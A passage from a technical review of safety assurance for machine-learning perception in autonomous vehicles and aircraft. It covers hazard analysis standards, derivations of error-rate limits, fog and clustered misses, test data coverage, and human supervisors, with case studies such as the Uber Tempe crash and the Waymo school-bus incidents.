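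These ratings look more precise than they are. Stolte and colleagues relied entirely on expert judgement for severity and controllability, and had data for only a few aspects of exposure. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, compares the models with a few fixed rules, such as assigning S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules did better than 12 of 18 language-model configurations on severity and 13 on controllability, but worse than all 18 on exposure. For exposure, they started from E4 for every urban road or highway and E3 for every car park, which is too crude to describe where a vehicle spends its time.

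*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes recording the evidence behind each controllability rating, including tests with deliberate faults and studies of human observers. Reviewers could then check the reasons for a rating, but someone would still have to decide whether those observers resemble the people on a particular street.

### Harm with nothing broken

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions and assumes that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended. That assumption is doubtful for a vehicle that has to interpret its surroundings. ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), therefore covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction. It lists machine learning among the techniques for which such hazards are especially relevant.

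Under this standard, harm begins with a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the specification omits something the vehicle needs to handle or a component does not perform well enough. The insufficiency can remain harmless for years until a specific circumstance, called a triggering condition, makes the vehicle behave dangerously.

The office robot can illustrate this, although ISO wrote the standard for road vehicles. Suppose the robot relies on a lidar that cannot detect glass. It passes safely through a glass door while the door is open. When someone closes the door, the lidar registers an empty corridor and the robot drives into the glass. The lidar's inability to detect glass is the insufficiency, and the closed door is the triggering condition.

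Harm may also require several conditions at once. ISO describes a level 2 motorway system with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and another prevents the camera from detecting that the driver is distracted. In this example, an accident happens only if both conditions occur while the driver is distracted. Testing each condition separately could miss this combination, and the car might pass every test with an attentive driver.

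In ISO's terminology, the hazard is the source of harm and the surrounding scenario is a contributing factor, whereas SACE includes the surroundings in the hazardous scenario. Either way, engineers have to consider the vehicle's behaviour and its surroundings together.

### New hazards or new causes

Machine learning clearly adds triggering conditions that engineers would not expect from other software, but it is less clear that it adds hazards. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers should first analyse how a vehicle might behave dangerously, whatever the cause. They would then investigate the possible causes, which could be an electronic fault, a weak sensor, a gap in the specification or a poorly performing model, using the appropriate standard for each.

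In the example, an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles on a city street, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The dangerous behaviour is staying in the lane at a speed that leaves too little room to brake. It arises because the specification does not cover hidden areas that may contain people, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. This analysis is the same whether or not the car uses machine learning. If it does, the developers must also include labelled examples of hidden areas in the training data.

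Osborne and colleagues note that the decisions they analyse can change only a vehicle's speed and direction, which is a strong reason to accept this argument. The pedestrian is in the same danger whether a distracted human driver, a hand-written program or a trained model passes the parked vehicles too fast. The approach also works for a model that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers may have no separate record of detected objects to examine, but they can still list the dangerous things the car might do.

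However, the example is a limited test, because Nolte and colleagues invented it as an illustration and did not rate its risks. They also chose a familiar hazard whose main cause, an incomplete specification, could affect any automated car. The example shows that their method can include a cause specific to machine learning, but it does not rule out new hazards created by machine learning.

Osborne et al. and McDermid et al. leave more room for new hazards. Osborne et al. write that autonomous decisions could bring hazards, or causes of hazards, that a human-controlled system would not have. Their examples include a robot that is unaware of the danger from blind corners or water on the floor. These examples fit better as new causes, because a person pushing a trolley can also hit someone at a blind corner or slip on a wet floor, though for different reasons.

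A harder case is the street art that an object detector labelled as a bus. Suppose a car brakes sharply because of a painting on a wall, and the car behind runs into it. In SACE's terms, the hazardous scenario is that the car brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind. The false detection of a bus is a cause, and the painting triggered it. This may look like a new hazard because few engineers would list a painted wall as a danger for a human driver, but human drivers also sometimes brake for no good reason. An analyst might have left that scenario out as too rare to matter, but with a trained model it could happen every time a car passes that wall.

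The hazards that do seem new come from removing the person rather than from machine learning. For example, a delivery robot might stop in a fire exit, where a human porter would move out of the way. A robot running on simple hand-written rules could also block the exit. Similarly, McDermid and colleagues write that autonomy and machine learning can contribute to existing hazards, but mention only autonomy as a source of new ones.

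For systems that move through a space, Nolte and colleagues are probably right that machine learning mostly brings new causes of known hazards. A team that replaces a hand-written pedestrian detector with a trained one can start from its existing list of hazards, and from its ratings if the vehicle, the place and the people are unchanged. But it has to search for triggering conditions from scratch and reconsider any behaviour it had dismissed as too unlikely, such as braking hard on an empty road.

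## How the operating conditions limit a model's error rate

Engineers use an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) to decide how rigorously to address a hazard, but they must still set a limit on how often a model may be wrong. That limit depends on what happens after an error and on how often the operating conditions produce inputs that the model gets wrong.

### Why failure probability changes with the place

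A trained model that has stopped learning gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so its errors are not random in the way that a worn part's failures are. Aviation's existing software guidance avoids failure probabilities and asks for a rigorous development process instead. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a model can still have a failure probability, because its inputs vary even if its answers to them do not. Pai defines it as

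Pr(failure) = Σₓ *e*(*x*) Pr(*x*).

The sum runs over every possible input *x*. The error indicator *e*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, and Pr(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in use.

Suppose a sign detector misses every snow-covered sign and no others. At an airport where snow covers the sign in one image out of 1,000, its failure probability is 0.001. At a colder airport, where snow covers the sign in one image out of 20, the same software has a failure probability of 0.05. A test score likewise depends on how often each condition appears in the test set, so it can mislead anyone who uses the model where those frequencies differ.

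### From a safety objective to a limit per image

Pai applies this idea to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The example comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A neural network checks each camera image for the sign, and simpler software decides from several images whether to alert the crew. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the alert.

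The pilot is the main safeguard, since an attentive pilot will see the sign and slow down. The safety assessment therefore rates a missing alert as "minor", the class for a slight loss of safety margin or a little extra work for the crew. Aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The assessment divides this allowance among the parts of the system and gives missed signs a share of 4 in 10,000 flights. It then halves that share because a flight encounters two No Entry signs on average, leaving a safety objective of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

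This number already depends on the airport. If a flight encountered four signs, the same reasoning would give 1 in 10,000. Similarly, Paterson and colleagues argue that engineers can turn an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles into a limit per sign only if they know how many stop signs a road vehicle will encounter.

The network in Pai's example gets 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, in any order. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability *p* and misses are independent, the failure probability follows from the binomial distribution:

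Pr(no alert) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images are misses. With *p* = 0.1, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the objective. It reaches the objective at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing and treats 0.124 as the ceiling for the true rate. Missing the sign in one image out of ten sounds poor, but the network has 12 attempts.

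The ceiling also depends on the confirmation rule. It rises to about 0.17 if the software needs only five detections and falls to about 0.08 if the software needs seven. Pai reports that the original study used five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, calculated from a Poisson distribution. For those values, the binomial formula gives about 4 failures in 10,000, twice the objective. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms out of the calculation and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic as a result.

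### How the limit depends on the pilot

The pilot's reaction time also affects how many images the network gets. In Pai's example, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) and can slow by 6 metres per second each second. The network has to detect signs within 85 metres, and the pilot takes three seconds to react. The distance left for detection is 85 metres minus the braking distance and the distance the aircraft covers while the pilot reacts. The first row of this table uses Pai's figures, and each other row changes one of them.

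| Case | Braking | Reaction | Left for detection | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pai's figures | 20 m | 46 m | 19 m | 1.2 s |
| Pilot reacts in 4 s | 20 m | 62 m | 3 m | 0.2 s |
| Wet surface halves the deceleration | 40 m | 46 m | None | None |
| Aircraft taxis at 20 knots | 9 m | 31 m | 45 m | 4.4 s |

At ten images a second, the software gets 12 images in 1.2 seconds. If the pilot needs one more second, there is time for only two images, so the software cannot collect six detections, however accurate the network is. On the wet surface, the aircraft cannot stop before the sign even if the alert comes at 85 metres. Lowering the speed limit adds more time than either the slower pilot or the wet surface takes away, and it may cost less than improving the network.

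Without a pilot, the safety objective would change. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider three uses of one sign-reading network. If it only reads signs aloud to a pilot, they rate a failure as minor and assign development level D. If it monitors for "do not enter" signs and can brake when the pilot does not respond, they assign level C. If the aircraft taxis with no pilot, they assign level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft. Levels C, B and A correspond to major, hazardous and catastrophic failures, according to TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*.

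Software whose failure would be more severe needs a more rigorous development process and a lower probability of failure. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel concluded that they could satisfy the software standard at level D with an adapted process. At level C and above, they found requirements that do not suit a neural network, such as checking that tests exercise the program's structure. Removing the pilot could make a failure more severe, and so leave developers without an accepted way to certify a network that they could have certified as a pilot's aid.

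### One per cent fog

Pai's formula uses one miss rate for all conditions. The following example is not Pai's, and its miss rates are invented. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images in clear weather and 30% in fog, and the other figures stay the same. The binomial formula then gives a missing alert in about 0.005% of clear operations and 3.9% of foggy ones. Tripling the miss rate per image makes a missing alert nearly 800 times as likely, because the system fails to alert only when the network misses the sign in at least seven images.

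| Share of operations in fog | Average miss rate per image | Missing alerts per 10,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.102 | 4.4 |
| 3% | 0.106 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 39 |

When fog is present in 1% of operations, the average miss rate is 0.102, well below the ceiling of 0.124, but the system fails more than twice as often as the objective allows. At 10% fog, the average is still below the ceiling, but the failure rate is nearly 20 times the objective. For the system to meet the objective, fog must be present in less than about 0.4% of operations.

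The 1% case slightly exceeds Pai's stricter test limit of 0.1, but meeting that limit would not solve the problem. If the miss rate in clear weather were 0.09, the average would be about 0.092, which is within the limit, but the system would still fail in about 4 of 10,000 operations. Foggy operations cause nearly 90% of the failures in the 1% case, but they are too rare to raise the average much.

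Developers could exclude fog from the domain, as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel do by requiring clear visibility, but then someone or something has to detect the fog. They could also give fog its own failure limit. In the 1% case, clear operations account for 0.5 of the 2 failures allowed per 10,000 operations, which leaves 1.5 for the 100 foggy ones. The system can therefore fail in at most 1.5% of foggy operations, so the network's miss rate in fog has to fall from 0.3 to about 0.25. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) divides the allowed risk for robots in a similar way, with a separate share for settings in which the vision model cannot detect hazards safely.

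Fog also makes it harder for the pilot to see the sign. The minor rating depends on the pilot usually noticing what the network misses, but in fog both may miss the same sign. An objective based on clear weather may therefore be too lenient in fog.

### When misses come together

The fog example still treats the 12 images of each sign as independent. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so whatever hides the sign in one will often hide it in the next. If the network always missed either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image would mean a missing alert in 10% of operations, 500 times the objective. The ceiling for *p* would then be 0.0002 instead of 0.124.

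Assuming that errors are independent also makes stricter objectives look easy to meet. If the objective were 100 times stricter, the binomial formula would lower the ceiling on the error rate only from 0.124 to about 0.06. Developers who relied on this result to remove the pilot would be assuming that a network that has just missed a sign six times is no more likely than before to miss it again.

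Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but argues that assuming independence is acceptable because the formula only sets requirements. Developers must then test the system on realistic sequences of related images, against both the limit per image and the limit of 2 in 10,000 operations. Pai also argues that random errors lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. A system that meets the requirements would therefore meet the objective.

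The safety argument has to rest on the limit per operation, because a network can meet the limit per image and still fail far too often. Testing whole approaches to a sign would reveal any clustering of misses, but a team would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000. The limit per image is still a useful target during development, when the team needs a quick way to reject poor networks.

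Road experiments suggest that clustering of errors is common in difficult conditions. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested five object detectors on simulated images from a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The car needed about 26 metres to stop. In one clear-weather run, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The detectors' average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and did not reach the required 0.75 until the car was less than 14 metres from the sign. In another run, at night in the rain, confidence rose to 0.68 and then fell to 0.55 as the car came closer. Across the experiments, fog and low light impaired detection the most.

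These runs show that one cause can spoil many images in a row, but they cannot tell us how often a real car would miss a sign, because they are selected examples and the detectors were trained on general photographs rather than driving scenes. The results for rain may be too favourable, because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance throughout. By their formula, a wet road can roughly double that distance, to 51 metres.

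*TRIM* (2026) tests a monitor on recorded driving. The monitor used a detector's internal activity to predict missed objects up to 1.5 seconds ahead, longer than the 1.2 seconds in Pai's example. The study covers only one detector. It also does not identify which object the detector missed, so some of the later misses may involve different objects.

The effect of clustered misses depends on how the rest of the system uses the detections. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1, a particular run of 14 would have a probability of 1 in 100 trillion. That figure doesn't apply if low sun can blind the camera for two seconds, because the misses would then not be independent.

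In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for errors that cluster together when they set limits for a lane detector on a US highway. The car's estimated position in the lane may be off by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 frames in a row, and the probability of a longer run must not exceed 6 in 10 billion. If errors were independent, a detector that was wrong in 86% of frames would meet this requirement. They instead assumed that the chance of an error grows by 5% with each frame, which gave a limit of 2.7%.

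Multiplying the 143 growing chances together gives that limit, but the chances exceed 1 after about 75 frames, so the calculation is a rough rule rather than a real probability. Shahbeigi and colleagues eventually allowed errors in 11.1% of frames, citing other safeguards and validation results without showing how these justify the higher figure. Their treatment of errors that recur whenever the same input appears is sounder. Such an error can be certain to persist, so they require developers to remove it rather than assign it a probability.

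### Test data that represent the domain

Even a correct limit is useful only if developers can measure the error rate that matters. Pai calculates how many test images this takes from a general bound:

*N* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true error rates, and *δ* is the allowed probability of a larger gap. Pai sets *ε* to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and *δ* to 0.001, which gives 26,393 images. The bound is pessimistic because it makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. A normal approximation would reduce the number to about 6,800. Either way, the images must come from a representative distribution and be independent, so 12 frames from one approach do not count as 12 images.

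Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tested their sign reader on far fewer images, about 150 synthetic ones for normal conditions and 50 real ones. It detected more than 99% of the signs. But with 200 images, Pai's bound gives an error rate only to within about 14 percentage points, so a high score on such a small test set proves little. The three say their aim was to demonstrate a process.

A large representative set can also contain too few of the images that matter most. If 1% of operations are foggy, a sample of 26,393 will include only about 264 images with fog. Developers can collect more, but the test set then no longer matches the frequencies in use. They can correct for this by measuring the failure rate *F* separately in each condition *c* and weighting it by *w*, the share of operations in that condition:

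Pr(failure) = Σ *w*(*c*) *F*(*c*).

For the 1% fog case, this is 0.01 × 3.9% + 0.99 × 0.005%, which again gives about 4.4 in 10,000. The weights have to come from weather records or operating logs, not the test set. A new airport needs new weights even if the measured failure rates still apply.

In AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues require development data to have four properties, which they apply to the traffic-sign detector:

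- **Relevance:** The data should match the place and the equipment. The developers have images from Germany for a car that will drive in the UK, so they must remove those with signs that UK roads do not have.
- **Completeness:** The data should cover the conditions in the domain. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.
- **Accuracy:** Labels should be correct. Each box should contain the whole stop sign even if something partly hides it.
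- **Balance:** Each class should have enough examples. The developers remove some of the many speed-limit signs and group rare wildlife warnings together.

Balancing the training data helps a model learn rare signs, but it makes the sign frequencies in the data less like those in use. The data for the final check may be skewed in a different way, because Paterson and colleagues want it to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. An unweighted score on either set is therefore not the failure probability in Pai's formula.

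Covering every combination of conditions also requires many images. Paterson and colleagues list six features, including four levels each of rain, fog and glare, which produce 1,728 combinations. Some cannot occur, but 26,393 images divided evenly among all of them would provide only about 15 each. Developers can supplement this coverage by adding artificial fog to test images until the model no longer meets its requirement. In an illustration by Paterson and colleagues, this happens at 0.5 on a scale of fog intensity. Someone still has to convert that value to visibility in metres before comparing it with the limit in the ODD.

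### Tracing the data to the domain

Developers can check coverage only if they know which conditions each image represents. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel sorted their test images into folders named after the requirements they tested, and reviewers confirmed that every requirement had at least one image. This is a reasonable start for a small project, but a single image of poor visibility provides almost no evidence about the miss rate in fog. Paterson and colleagues use a table with a row for each image and columns for the levels of rain, fog and glare. Developers can find the shortage of heavy-rain images by counting the entries in each column.

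Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes a more formal method. Developers first describe the ODD in ordinary language, then identify its dimensions, such as road type and weather, and turn it into a formal set of scenarios. They compare an existing dataset with those dimensions, remove images the domain does not need and collect images for scenarios that lack them. They can then trace in both directions, finding the images that support a scenario or checking whether an image belongs in the domain. The second check would catch the German signs.

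Rabe suggests checking whether the data cover all the scenarios, whether each scenario has enough data and whether the data represent the domain without bias. Only the last check concerns Pr(*x*). A dataset could include thousands of images of every scenario and still show fog more or less often than it occurs in the domain. Rabe's method is a doctoral research plan, and its main tests on public driving datasets are still to come.

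Shahbeigi and colleagues set the model's requirements separately for parts of the ODD, which they call partial operational domains. They begin with one set of conditions, such as sunny weather, and add others, such as rain, until the parts cover all the conditions relevant to the model. This would let developers state a separate miss rate for fog and trace it to the foggy images that support it. So far, they have worked out the numbers only for the initial set of conditions.

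They leave out attributes that do not affect the model, to keep the number of combinations manageable, and record each omission so that a reviewer can challenge it. But if nobody considers an attribute, such as air temperature in the take-off example from Kaakai and colleagues, there is no recorded omission to challenge. A dataset collected entirely on cool days could then pass every coverage check.

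## Drivers, supervisors and remote assistants

Pai's limit on missed taxiway signs assumes a pilot who reacts to an alert within three seconds. The system's ODD lists visibility and speed but not the pilot's alertness, and a drowsy pilot could miss an alert on a clear, dry day. Safety engineers disagree about where a safety case should record such facts.

### Whether a person's state belongs in the ODD

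One view, which ISO 34503 takes, limits the ODD to external conditions and leaves out the role of drivers and dispatchers. An engineer can check most external conditions with a sensor or a map, and the ODD stays the same whoever sits in the driver's seat.

Louhichi and Sassi (2023), in *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*, argue that such an ODD is not enough to support a safety argument. A train can be inside its ODD and still cause harm because its sensors miss something or a person misunderstands the system. They therefore use a broader term, the "operational design condition" (ODC), which combines the ODD with the capabilities of the system and the people who work with it. They divide human capabilities into recognition, judgement and action, and list distraction, drowsiness and overconfidence among the human problems. While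 the train is running, the ODC narrows as the system or the person becomes less capable.

The campus shuttle's ODD, for example, requires a working link to the control room. If the link works but the only dispatcher has fainted, the shuttle is still inside its ODD on the external view. On the broader view, it has left its operating conditions and should respond as it would to a lost link.

Developers who choose the external view need separate claims in the safety case that someone is present, trained, awake and free to respond. They also need a rule for what the vehicle does when one of those claims stops being true. Without such a rule, software that monitors only the ODD will report no problem when that happens.

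The broader view puts these conditions in one place, but developers must then show that the vehicle can detect them. UN rules already require some level 3 systems to check that the driver is available, and a camera can detect closed eyes, but no camera can detect overconfidence. Adding a person's state also enlarges the analysis, as any new attribute does.

Louhichi and Sassi have not yet applied the ODC to a real railway, so there is no evidence that it uncovers more hazards. It probably matters less where developers record a person's state than whether the vehicle responds when that state changes. A reasonable compromise is to list states that the vehicle can detect, such as an empty seat, alongside the limits of the ODD. Slower problems, such as poor training, can have their own claims and evidence.

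### What each role requires

People who work with automated vehicles have three main roles, which place different demands on them.

| Role | Must perceive | Must know | Must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervisor, such as a level 2 driver | The road and the system's behaviour, without a prompt | Where the system tends to fail | Notice an error and correct it | From the first sign of the error until the collision |
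| Driver who takes over on request, at level 3 | The request, then the road | What the system can no longer handle | Regain control and deal with the situation | The length of the warning |
| Remote assistant, at level 4 | Camera images and a question from the car | Local traffic law and what the car will do with the answer | Answer the question or suggest a path | As long as the car can safely wait |

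The supervisor has the hardest perceptual task because they must notice the system's errors without a prompt. NHTSA's controllability ratings fell from C3 to C1 when the driver was attentive, so a safety case that relies on the lower rating has to demonstrate that attention. A remote assistant gets a prompt, but sees only what the car's cameras transmit and may never have visited the street.

### A supervisor who stopped watching

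On 18 March 2018 a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona, at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. Its design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

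The operator was looking at a phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and managers rarely reviewed the recordings that would have revealed inattention. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists oversight of the safety driver and the company's safety culture among the issues it examined.

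Uber's safety argument thus relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, but Uber did not check that the operator was watching. That assumption is hard to defend because people tend to watch less closely when a system rarely fails. Suppose an early system makes one dangerous error an hour and its supervisor misses 1% of them, which leaves one uncorrected error every 100 hours. Engineers then reduce the system's errors to one every 100 hours, but the supervisor relaxes and misses 10% of them. An uncorrected error now occurs every 1,000 hours, whereas it would occur every 10,000 hours if the supervisor still missed only 1%. Developers therefore have to measure the supervisor's performance again whenever the software improves.

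### How quickly drivers take over

A level 3 driver does not have to watch the road, so the safety case depends on how quickly that driver can take back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that average takeover times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds across studies. At 100 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in 0.69 seconds, 76 metres in 2.72 seconds and 550 metres in 19.79 seconds. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, with manufacturer averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

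A safety case has to account for slow drivers, so the average takeover time is the wrong number to use. Suppose takeover times have the review's average of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a lognormal distribution, which allows for a long tail of slow responses. About 16% of takeovers would then take more than 4 seconds, and 0.9% more than 8 seconds. Even a 10-second warning, nearly four times the average, would be too short for about 0.27% of takeovers.

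Recent experiments vary how much warning drivers get and what distracts them. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used a simulator connected to a real vehicle and warned participants of roadworks 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds ahead. In one condition, participants read a printed book of their choice. The study cites earlier evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover, because people use some of the extra time. Extending the warning from 4 to 10 seconds would then leave the driver 4.2 to 4.8 more seconds after the takeover, rather than six. The car would also have to recognise the roadworks earlier, from about 280 metres away at 100 km/h. A driver who is slow to take over therefore makes the perception model's task harder, as the slower pilot does in Pai's example.

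*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which each participant took control of the vehicle nine times at 100 km/h. The researchers combined three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three levels of a memory task. They also asked participants how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way. This question was useful because a driver can press a pedal quickly without yet understanding the traffic.

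*Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave 42 people warnings of 4, 8 or 12 seconds with a visible countdown. They took control by pressing a red button on the steering wheel. The researchers excluded five of them for reasons that included motion sickness and faults in the simulated autopilot.

All three experiments can compare warnings and distractions under controlled conditions, but they probably overstate how ready drivers would be on the road. At Delft, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, the experimenter told participants to start their task about a minute before each request. Someone who has read for an hour on an empty motorway has much less reason to expect a request, and someone who has fallen asleep may not respond at all. Developers who use these results to choose a warning time therefore also need evidence from long,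 uneventful drives.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Under the SAE definition that the NTSB uses, a remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle information or advice from elsewhere, and does not have to take over the driving. Companies differ in how much control they give these assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that its specialists cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. Tesla's remote assistants can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

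A remote assistant's advice can still put a car in the wrong place. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

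The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anyone.

It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry, so a monitor that checked only those conditions would have raised no alert. The car had also done the most important thing correctly by stopping. Its safety then depended on a person whom the ODD does not describe.

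Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a limited role for assistants, who respond to specific requests with advice that the car can use or reject. This is a safeguard when an assistant suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it. It is much weaker when the car sends a factual question because its own detection is uncertain. If an assistant wrongly answers "No" when asked whether lights are flashing, the car can reject the answer only by giving more weight to its own evidence of flashing lights, which it did not do in Austin.

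Markey's office cites the event as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold local licences, but this assistant was in Michigan. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres. A delay that short is unlikely to explain the event, because the car was standing still and the stop arms remained extended after the assistant answered. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

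Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant must be acceptably safe in combination. A safety case should therefore assess them together. Evidence that the car usually stops for buses and that assistants usually answer correctly does not show that the car will stay stopped, unless someone also examines what happens when an assistant's answer conflicts with the car's own assessment.

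### A recall for a different cause

Waymo had already recalled its cars for passing school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, the company attributed the problem to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

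The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo identified the fault in October and installed an update to correct it between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. He gave no rates for either. Five other drivers passed the bus on 12 January, which suggests that human drivers are not a demanding standard on some streets.

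The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. to protect children, in effect requesting a narrower ODD. Waymo refused, according to the district's account in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The restriction would have prevented the event of 12 January, which fell within those hours.

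On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

That reply is encouraging but hard to interpret. School buses run much less during the summer holidays, and the number of citations also depends on which buses carry cameras and how many cars Waymo operates nearby. A rate per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus would account for all of this. The January event also shows that violations can continue even if the recall fixed its intended fault. The November correction addressed the car's prediction about blocking the bus, and would not prevent an assistant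 from giving a wrong answer.

### When many cars need the same people

A remote assistant can also cause trouble by not answering. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

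Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and Waymo attributed some of them to ordinary congestion. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, described the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but some cars must have stopped more than once.

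According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), one of the waiting cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed fire crews. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. SFMTA cautions that its records understate the disruption and cannot fully separate it from the effects of the power cut.

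At the time of its February 2026 account, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. A simple queueing model can show why that number might be ample on most days and too small during a power cut. Let *k* be the number of assistants, *λ* the number of requests per minute and *s* the average time an answer takes, in minutes. The average number of assistants needed is *a* = *λs*. If *a* is less than *k*, the share of requests that have to wait is

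*C* = *B* / (1 − (*a*/*k*)(1 − *B*)), where *B* = (*a*ᵏ/*k*!) / Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (*a*ⁱ/*i*!).

Those requests wait *s*/(*k* − *a*) minutes on average. If *a* is greater than *k*, the queue keeps growing.

Waymo does not publish its request rate, and all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often assistants intervene, so the following rates are invented. Suppose any of the 70 assistants can answer any request, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and answer times vary randomly around an average of 30 seconds. Each of the 3,000 cars normally sends one request every half hour, which makes 100 requests a minute. During the power cut, 450 cars each send one extra request every ten minutes.

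| Situation | Requests per minute | Assistants needed | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
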